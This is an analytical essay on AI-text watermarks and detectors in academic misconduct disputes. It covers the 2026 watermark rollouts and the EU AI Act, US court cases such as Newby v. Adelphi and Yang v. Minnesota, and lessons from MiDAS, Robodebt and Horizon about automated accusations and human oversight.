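In August 2026 Anthropic promised that a tool for checking text would be available "soon". *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that most people still couldn't test for the watermark in late November. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations use its checker, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Restricting access also makes it harder for a dishonest writer to keep editing a text until the watermark is no longer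 detected. But it also means that an accused student can't repeat the test and may have to trust the company's result, much as earlier students had to trust Turnitin's.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, shows how hard it is for an outsider to confirm even that a model has a watermark. Using only prompts and responses, Desyatirikov tested whether word preferences changed with the preceding digits, as they would under a keyed watermark. Ten initial versions of the test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the model is watermarked.

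In a redesigned test, the digits shifted Fable's word choices by up to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, which broke the audit's rules. An unmarked open model had also shown a shift of 0.59 in a similar test. Desyatirikov therefore called the planned result inconclusive. By 8 November Anthropic listed the two comparison models as marked, and one of them now showed a shift as large as Fable's. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but reaching that conclusion took thousands of responses, far more text than a student contesting a result has in one essay.

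### The law in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. A later regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Ball (2026), *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

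A code of practice sets out how companies can meet the duty, and it has about 190 signatories, according to Anthropic. The code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, and accept that watermarking shorter text could harm its quality (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Short exam answers and discussion posts could therefore lack a watermark even when a company follows the code.

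Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that the law also places separate disclosure duties on organisations that publish AI-generated content. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, these duties cover content on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that has had genuine human review or editorial control. These duties do not make a watermark proof of misconduct at a university, and a publisher that wants to forbid AI writing must still do so in its own rules.

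The United States has no federal requirement to watermark AI text. California's AI Transparency Act, as signed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Europe's law is therefore the important one for essays and manuscripts. Its effect elsewhere depends on whether companies apply the same watermark worldwide.

### What a watermark can prove

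A watermark shows that a model probably chose some of the words. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, told China Science Daily that a watermark can be a clue to a text's origin but can't establish how much of it a person wrote.

The kind of help Claude gives also affects whether a checker can detect the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that using Claude merely to clean up or translate a human draft could mark it. Anthropic later explained that correcting only grammar and punctuation leaves Claude so few words to choose that a checker may find no watermark, whereas in a translation Claude chooses every word. A researcher who spent a year writing a paper in Portuguese and had Claude translate it would therefore submit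 a fully marked text.

Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* that even perfect detection might reveal little about how much a person contributed intellectually. Webb-Davies made a similar argument about detectors. This is a strong objection to using a watermark to measure originality or effort. It matters less where a rule concerns the wording itself, such as the NeurIPS limit on AI writing in position papers, or where a writer denies that AI wrote or edited any of the text. A strong watermark in a long essay would seriously undermine such a denial, provided the writer hadn't quoted watermarked text and nobody else had altered the file.

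The lack of a watermark can't support a denial in the same way. Simbarashe Kundizeza's "The Blue Fighter" dates from spring 2025, more than a year before Claude and ChatGPT began to mark text. A search for their watermarks would have found nothing whether or not he had used either tool. The Caine Prize would still have needed his drafts and correspondence to clear him.

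## What courts and regulators have decided

The Caine Prize agreed to examine the drafts and letters that cleared Simbarashe Kundizeza. A student whose university ignores such evidence can go to court, and several American students have. The best-known win is *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026).

### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby enrolled at Adelphi, a private university in New York State, in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for autistic students. In November he submitted an essay for a world civilisation course after getting help from a Bridges tutor. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, because Turnitin's detector had returned a score of 100%. According to Newsday, Adelphi also considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said that his disabilities and the tutoring had influenced his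 style.

Oelze's report says that Newby denied using AI to fabricate the essay but admitted using Grammarly, which corrects grammar and can also generate text. In his court petition, Newby says he denied using Grammarly to write the essay. Both accounts could be true if he used Grammarly only for corrections.

Newby objected in writing and sent results from two other detectors his parents had run, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, which both gave the essay a 0% chance of being AI-written. On 3 December, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day, Oelze wrote to Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He encouraged Newby to do so. Newby appealed, and Lacombe rejected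 the appeal two days later, explaining that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence and reasoning good enough.

A workshop is a light penalty, but Inside Higher Ed's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a second plagiarism offence at Adelphi can lead to suspension or expulsion. Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and private universities. Judge Randy Sue Marber had to consider whether Adelphi acted without a sound basis in reason or fact, and whether it substantially followed its own rules. Adelphi argued that "rational evidence" supported the finding and that only its academic integrity code applied, not its broader code of conduct. The judgment records no argument from Adelphi that Turnitin's detector is accurate.

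Marber ruled against Adelphi on 28 January 2026. She held that Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, which left the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also held that the code of conduct did apply. It promised Newby an adviser of his choice, but he never had one. It also promised him a meaningful opportunity to be heard, yet Lacombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors. Lacombe had also issued the original decision and then ruled on the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless. Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to expunge it from Newby's record. She did not grant his request for a tuition refund.

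The email is the weakest of these grounds. Oelze complained about the procedure and suggested what Newby might write, but he didn't clearly say he had changed his mind about the essay. The other faults don't depend on the email. The parents' detector results also prove little about who wrote the essay, since some detectors miss much AI text. But a university that accepts one detector's score as evidence has no good reason to ignore the results of two others.

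Marber sits on the New York State Supreme Court in Nassau County, which despite its name is a trial court, so her decision doesn't bind courts in other states. Inside Higher Ed made the common mistake of attributing the ruling to a federal judge. Marber did not rule that Turnitin's detector is unreliable, that universities may not use detectors, or that Newby wrote the essay himself. Adelphi might have won with the same detector score if it had let him bring an adviser, weighed his evidence and given the appeal to someone else.

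### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, lost a similar case with far more at stake. In August 2024 he took an eight-hour exam that banned AI tools. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a law firm's summary, the graders suspected him because his answers didn't resemble his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. When they put the questions to ChatGPT, they found nearly identical examples and phrasing, including some exact matches. Yang, whose first language is Southern Min, told the Minnesota Daily that he used ChatGPT to check his grammar but had not used it in this exam.

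The university gave Yang months of notice and a formal hearing, where an advocate questioned witnesses for him. The five-member panel found against him unanimously and expelled him, and a vice provost upheld the decision. Because he was expelled, Yang also lost his legal status as an international student.

Sources disagree about how much an AI detector contributed to Yang's expulsion from the University of Minnesota. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece, says that the hearing "relied heavily on GPTZero". Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that Yang objected to the panel admitting an AI-probability score, but that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Most likely, the score was in the file but the panel based its decision on other evidence. The panel noted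 irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony, and it trusted the graders to recognise AI writing.

Correct answers to the same exam question will overlap no matter who writes them, so a resemblance to ChatGPT's answer means little unless other candidates' answers resemble it less. Exact matches in wording are stronger evidence because they are harder to explain by chance. The graders may have been able to recognise AI writing, as some people can, but Russell and colleagues found that readers without this skill were nearly as confident as readers who had it.

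The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld Yang's expulsion on 2 February 2026. It reviewed whether the university had followed its own procedures and respected his constitutional right to due process, and whether "substantial evidence" supported the finding. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough, even if another reasonable person would not. Yang complained that he had received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months and had been able to contest them.

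A federal judge had already dismissed another of Yang's lawsuits in October 2025. The judge rejected the claim that the expulsion was arbitrary and considered the complaint about procedure premature because Yang had not yet used every remedy available in Minnesota. LCW describes the dismissal as "without prejudice", which means he may sue again, while Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports a dismissal with prejudice. They are probably describing different claims, as Mealey's discusses the claim that the expulsion was arbitrary.

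Yang also complained to a state tribunal that the university had given his data to ChatGPT and a detection tool and had let falsified evidence into his record. In *Order of Dismissal*, McKenzie (2025) rejected the privacy complaint because Yang had cited no law against using AI software to investigate cheating, and the exam answers in his exhibits didn't identify him. As for the complaint about evidence, the tribunal had no power to overturn university discipline.

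### Fair procedure and true accusations

These judges reviewed how the university had reached its decision and whether it had enough evidence to make that decision reasonable. They did not decide for themselves whether the student had used AI. A guilty student can therefore win if the process was unfair. A court can also uphold a finding against an innocent student. In the earlier example of a university whose investigators are right in 93% of their findings, 98 innocent students are found responsible. If the university gave each of them notice, a hearing and an impartial appeal, a court would probably uphold all 98 findings.

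Judges defer to schools because they don't want to replace teachers' judgments with their own. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) describes a Massachusetts case in which parents asked a federal court to raise their son's grade and erase a detention after his school in Hingham disciplined him for using AI on a history project. In a preliminary decision in November 2024, the court refused because the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke the rules.

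A detector's accuracy can still matter legally despite this deference. If a score were a university's only evidence, a court could ask whether it was a rational basis for the decision, and the answer would depend on the detector's error rates. Marber didn't have to decide that question because she found other faults. The law firm Steptoe, in *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, advises universities to treat detectors as screening tools and to let students challenge a detector's reliability at the hearing. A student can do that properly only if the university discloses which version and threshold it used and what it knows about the false positive rate.

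The right to a fair procedure also depends on who makes the accusation. The US Constitution requires public universities such as Minnesota to provide due process. Private universities such as Adelphi mainly have to follow their own rules, although LCW notes that California requires private schools to give students notice and a chance to respond when they face serious discipline. A publisher usually owes a novelist only what the contract says. A writer who sued an accuser for defamation might get a ruling on who wrote the book, because a true accusation is not defamatory.

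### The Yale case

Yale suspended Thierry Rignol, a French businessman in its executive MBA program, for one year because of his conduct during an investigation into his exam, not for using AI. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he took the four-hour exam in spring 2024. It was open-book but barred the internet and AI. A teaching assistant flagged only his exam among 72, partly because it ran to 30 pages when most were closer to 20.

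A professor then ran the exam through GPTZero, which rated several answers as likely AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's, and that Rignol had done relatively badly on the question where AI was least helpful. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours but never tested this. Rignol replied that GPTZero is biased against non-native English writers like him. He also claims that Yale's policies prohibit such tools, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension* (2025).

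Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for the Microsoft Word file behind his PDF. At his hearing in November 2024, he explained that he had no Word file because he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He supplied the Pages file about an hour after the hearing. The committee also wanted to examine his laptop that day, and he asked to bring it the following week. That evening the committee suspended him for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. After he appealed, a dean asked the committee to decide that too. It found that he had used AI, citing strong similarities to ChatGPT's answers, and gave him an F.

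A judge pointed out at a later hearing that Rignol could have avoided much of this by mentioning Pages when Yale first asked. Even so, Yale suspended him for a year over how he produced his records before it had decided whether he had cheated, which should worry anyone who relies on process records to protect the innocent.

In May 2025 a federal judge refused to reinstate Rignol while his lawsuit continued, finding that he had not shown irreparable harm because money could compensate him for lost earnings if he won. She did not rule on GPTZero or on whether he had cheated. In November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). According to eDiscovery Today, by August 2026 the lawsuit had grown to 13 claims and 125 docket entries and was still far from trial. The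 suspension was due to end in autumn 2025, so even a complete victory would come too late to prevent it.

### Discrimination claims in Michigan and California

A University of Michigan student with generalised anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder claims that her instructors mistook the effects of her disabilities for signs of AI use. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that the university put her on disciplinary probation and required a 1,000-word reflective essay. She sued in February 2026, alleging violations of two disability laws and of due process.

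The Michigan student's complaint names no detector. According to GradPilot, it alleges that her instructor gave an AI system her own outline and treated the similarity between its output and her essay as proof. If that is what happened, the test was nearly worthless, because two essays built from the same outline will resemble each other whoever wrote them. The graders in the Minnesota case avoided this particular problem by giving ChatGPT only the exam questions. The Michigan case shows that a university can make a dubious accusation without buying a detector.

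The court refused her a preliminary injunction in May 2026, GradPilot reports, and a motion to dismiss the case was pending in June. On 28 July the judge refused to let her sue as "Jane Doe". The student had argued that being publicly linked to alleged dishonesty could damage her career as a physician, but the judge held that such fears don't outweigh the presumption that court proceedings are open. Rignol lost the same argument in the Yale case. A student who asks a federal court to clear their name may therefore have to be publicly linked to the accusation for years, with no assurance that the court will ever decide whether it was true, so many innocent students would reasonably prefer to accept a workshop rather than sue.

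GradPilot also reports that a parent, Takashi Kato, sued the Palo Alto school district in California in May 2026. Turnitin had scored his son's essay on *The Crucible* at 76%. Kato alleges that the school flagged boys in the class far more often than girls, and that administrators ran his son's handwritten rewrite through Turnitin without the family's consent. He is suing under Title IX and Title VI, federal laws that bar schools receiving federal money from discriminating by sex and by race or national origin, respectively. The case was newly filed when GradPilot updated its tracker in June.

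Numbers from one class are weak evidence of bias. If a detector flagged five essays at random in a class of 15 boys and 15 girls, four or more of the five would belong to boys about one time in six. Boys might also have used AI more often, in which case an accurate detector would flag more of them. Since 2001, the US Supreme Court has allowed private individuals to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so a detector's unequal error rates would probably not be enough by themselves. Kato would have a stronger case if he could show that the school knew about a disparity and chose to act on the flags anyway.

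### The order against Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, has addressed detector accuracy more directly than any of these courts. Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the Commission said testing showed it was about 53% accurate on general-purpose text. According to the Commission's complaint, Workado had trained the model to classify academic writing. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims it cannot support.

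A detector with 53% accuracy is almost useless as evidence. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it might catch 56% of the AI texts and flag 50% of the human ones. At a university where AI wrote 10% of the essays, AI would have written only about 11% of the essays the detector flagged, so a flag would barely change the probability that AI wrote an essay.

No court tested the lower figure, which GradPilot writes that the Commission "found," because Workado settled the case through a consent order. The order applies only to Workado's advertising. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for other detectors or give a wrongly accused student any remedy. It is mainly useful to universities as a warning to ask vendors what kind of text they used to measure their advertised accuracy.

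### Ombudsmen and education regulators

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's own appeals can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA) instead of going to court. Like the American courts, the OIA examines whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision. It cannot legally overrule academic judgment, which may include a marker's opinion that a passage doesn't read like a student's work, but it can review whether the university showed the student the evidence and considered their drafts. If the OIA upholds a complaint, it can recommend that the university rehear the case or pay compensation.

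Since 2023, Australia's higher-education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency, has published guidance urging universities to redesign assessment instead of depending on their ability to detect AI, much as Sydney has done with its two lanes. Redesign may reduce future accusations, but it provides no way to reopen past cases.

### High-risk AI in European education

The EU AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". This clearly covers software that watches students during an exam, but less clearly covers a detector that checks a finished essay. A take-home exam is a test, but the detector examines the text afterwards, and ordinary coursework may not count as a test. The Act also lists systems intended to evaluate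 learning outcomes. This might include a detector whose score directly reduced a student's mark, although the developer could argue that the detector estimates authorship rather than learning.

A system on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment. Detector companies that tell universities to use a score only to open an inquiry could easily argue that their products qualify. The experiment by Du and colleagues weakens that argument, because teachers who saw a high AI score gave the same paper a much lower mark before any inquiry had begun.

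If essay detectors count as high-risk, their developers will have to declare how accurate they are and check the training data for bias. They will also have to design the software so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Universities will have to assign competent people to oversee it. A student seriously affected by a decision could demand an explanation of the detector's role, whereas Newby and Yang had to seek one through litigation.

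These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation that gave existing AI systems more time to add watermarks also postponed the high-risk rules for education to 2 December 2027. Publishers and literary prizes are outside the education category, so the rules will not give novelists the same protection.

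## What earlier automated accusation systems show

The European rules for high-risk AI rely partly on human oversight to catch a system's mistakes. Public bodies in Michigan, Australia and Britain had already used software to accuse people of fraud, theft or owing money, and for years their staff, appeal procedures and courts failed to correct the errors. Auditors, judges and public inquiries later worked out what had gone wrong, which rarely happens after a university misconduct case.

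### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020). MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had declared. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, but it could not assess intent. Claimants received a finding of intentional fraud if they didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, or if they gave certain multiple-choice answers, even when they denied intending to mislead anyone.

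The penalty could be four times the overpayment. After Patti Jo Cahoo failed to answer a questionnaire in her online account, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she no longer claimed benefits. When people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a first review, in which Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had been passed to an investigator. If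 the 40,195 include the first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, so 93% is too high for the whole period.

The agency explained that in most of the cases where a MiDAS fraud finding was reversed, the claimant had still received benefits they weren't owed but had not intended fraud.

The investigators may have prevented some errors, but they may also have received different kinds of cases. Either way, 44% is a poor result for a human check. One likely reason is that staff who decided cases applied the same "logic trees" as the software, including the rule that silence meant fraud. CSG, a consulting firm, had recommended that an examiner review the system's decisions, but the examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive.

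Claimants sued, and state auditors, the US Department of Labor and Congressman Sander Levin investigated or pressed for a review. So did local journalists, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) recounts. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million, and the state later agreed to a separate $20 million settlement. That settlement covered 3,206 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, whereas the fraud allegations had involved 49,910. One reason for the gap is that the state's Supreme Court had excluded everyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015, according to Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022).

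### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's income evenly over a period. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job and then claims benefits. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported earning nothing. The annual total is correct, but the debt calculated from it is false. (Michigan had a similar policy for spreading earnings when it lacked better information.)

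Robodebt removed much of the checking that staff had done and left people to disprove the debts. That could be difficult because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and someone who received a notice in 2016 might need payslips from five years earlier. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". Her Royal Commission also concluded that averaging as Robodebt used it was inconsistent with social security law, according to LSJ. An official who checked every calculation would therefore still have approved unlawful debts.

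The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It also quotes a minister's figure of 433,000 victims, which probably includes people who received a debt notice but never paid.

According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. No internal check stopped the scheme in its first four years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the averaged debts to zero. The Conversation credits activists, journalists, politicians and legal aid lawyers with securing the remedy.

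### Horizon

Britain's Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to record transactions in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office pursued the branch manager for the missing money. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence of a fault, and branch managers had little access to such evidence. According to The Independent, prosecutors won convictions against about 1,000 people during the period the public inquiry examined.

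Many people handled the cases built on Horizon's figures. The Justice Gap describes the case of Kamran Ashraf, who ran a branch in London. An audit found a £25,000 shortfall, and investigators searched his home and business. A solicitor advised him to plead guilty, partly to spare his pregnant wife further investigation, and he was convicted of theft. The system could fail without any of these people being careless, as long as each of them accepted the shortfall as real. People could also mistake a guilty plea made under such pressure for evidence that Horizon had been right.

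The errors became public largely because 555 postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, which ruled in 2019 that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the inquiry, wrote that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024. By June 2025, victims had made 9,887 compensation claims, and the schemes had accepted 6,420 of them (Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). The BBC reports that the inquiry found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

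### What detectors have in common with these systems

Michigan's MiDAS treated a mismatch between records as intent to defraud, Robodebt treated an average as actual income, and the Post Office treated a figure in its accounts as missing cash. A university that punishes a student because of a detector's score first infers from the text's style that AI wrote it, then infers that the student broke a rule. The second inference can be wrong even when the first is right, as Michigan's reversals of MiDAS fraud findings show.

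The burden of proof also shifted to the accused in similar ways. Michigan treated people who did not respond as guilty, and Micah Oelze complained that Adelphi's procedure seemed to hold students responsible unless they objected again. Australian Catholic University asked students for notes and search histories, much as Robodebt left people to find old payslips. A welfare recipient could ask a former employer or a bank for records, but nobody else has a record of how a student wrote an essay at home. Unlike the postmasters, who had no second accounting system to consult, students can run an essay through another detector, although a different score is weak evidence of who wrote it.

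Detector companies are more candid about errors than the Post Office was, but warnings such as Turnitin's also shift responsibility to the instructor. In Michigan, CSG and the software supplier, FAST, argued that the claimants' injuries were not "fairly traceable" to them. The agency had written the decision rules, but the court let the claim continue because both companies had worked closely with the agency on the system, including its deficient notices. Orion Newby's successful case was against Adelphi, not Turnitin, so it did not settle whether a detector company shares responsibility for a wrongful accusation.

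The closest parallel with AI-text detectors is the lack of feedback about wrong accusations. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings, about 7% of the total. If the agency had counted every unappealed finding as correct, it would have estimated its error rate at 7% or less. When it reviewed those unappealed findings, it reversed about 70% of them. Many claimants hadn't known about the accusation in time to appeal. Students usually do know, but a wrongly accused student may accept a workshop or a lower mark because an appeal would take months. If the university counts that case as a correct flag, it will overestimate the detector's accuracy.

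### Where the comparison breaks down

MiDAS followed fixed rules, Robodebt did simple arithmetic and Horizon kept accounts. None of them estimated who had written a text, so their error rates can't be applied to detectors. Michigan's review upheld at most about 15% of MiDAS's fully automated fraud findings. Nearly all of a very accurate detector's flags can be correct even when only 2% of essays are AI-generated, so such a flag justifies much more suspicion than a MiDAS finding did.

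The earlier systems also led to heavier penalties than most detector cases do. Prison and seized wages are worse than a failed assignment, though an expulsion or a cancelled book deal can cost someone more money than a typical Robodebt notice.

Students can also adapt to a detector by rewriting AI text until it passes, whereas benefit claimants can't edit their employers' wage reports. If the government had published Robodebt's exact calculation, anyone with a payslip could have exposed the flaw, but publishing how a detector works could help dishonest writers evade it. A university takes less risk by publishing the detector's error rates and its own rules for using scores.

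Finally, wrongful AI accusations are harder to count afterwards. Michigan could check old wage records and reverse tens of thousands of findings, but a university reopening old cases would often have only the essay and the detector's score to check.

### Whether human oversight works

Many governments let officials use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that most evidence is against all three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

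People who review the output of automated systems sometimes trust it too much and sometimes override it badly. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often departed from risk scores, but many did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

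Green also objects that oversight rules can legitimise faulty tools. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and upheld one sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it is not allowed to change any decision. Oversight can also shift blame to the people using the tool. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a university might keep an unreliable detector because its rules forbid relying on the score alone, and then blame an instructor who did.

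*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in an American child protection agency, provides the best evidence that people and algorithms can work well together. Teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 children in the trial, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal from home. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

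The workers used details of the new report that the algorithm lacked, rather than simply following its score, and the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate is less certain than the trial's main result, because there was no group of children for whom the algorithm alone made decisions.

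This weakens any claim that human oversight always fails, but it supports Green's demand for testing each arrangement before relying on it. The social workers had information of their own, discussed each case as a group and knew what data the score used. A marker alone with a flagged essay has none of these advantages, though a supervisor who has discussed several drafts with the student has the most important one, information of their own.

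Researchers disagree about how to tell whether oversight is real. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) looks at how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A low rejection rate would be a useful warning sign for MiDAS, but it would be misleading for an accurate detector, because a careful reviewer would seldom overturn its flags. Green adds that frequent overrides may be mistaken. Giving reviewers some cases with known answers would be a better test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in reviewers' training and ensuring that nobody's career suffers for overriding the system. Even a good reviewer can correct only the cases they receive, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes of public services. In Michigan, most of the unappealed findings never reached an investigator.

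### Safeguards that failed and safeguards worth copying

Michigan gave claimants up to five stages of appeal, ending in state court, but so few used them that the errors stayed hidden. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a federal appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity. It noted that the four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices and could have appealed before the state took their money. Appeal rights can therefore help protect officials in court even when they correct few mistakes.

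Michigan now prohibits fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies, but an official who applied the old logic trees by hand might still reach the same wrong result. The agency's practice since August 2015 offers more protection, because staff must investigate each case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information (Cwiek (2016)). A university would do the equivalent by requiring evidence of the breach itself and never treating a missed deadline or a missing draft as proof.

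The review of unappealed findings is the safeguard most worth copying. A university could have outsiders examine a random sample of the AI cases that students did not contest. These reviewers could count how many findings rested only on a detector score, even though they often couldn't establish who wrote the essay.

Robodebt's three years of public criticism also suggest that an institution should decide in advance what would make it stop using a system. Green proposes that an agency publicly justify an algorithm before adopting it and keep monitoring it afterwards. A university could go further and set the error rate, or the share of unsupported findings, at which it would suspend the detector. Without such a threshold, the people who chose the software decide whether complaints are serious enough to suspend it.

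Correcting past mistakes requires a list of the people affected. Michigan could reopen cases that nobody had appealed because it had a record of every fraud finding, but a university has no record of students whose instructors saw a high detector score and quietly lowered their marks.
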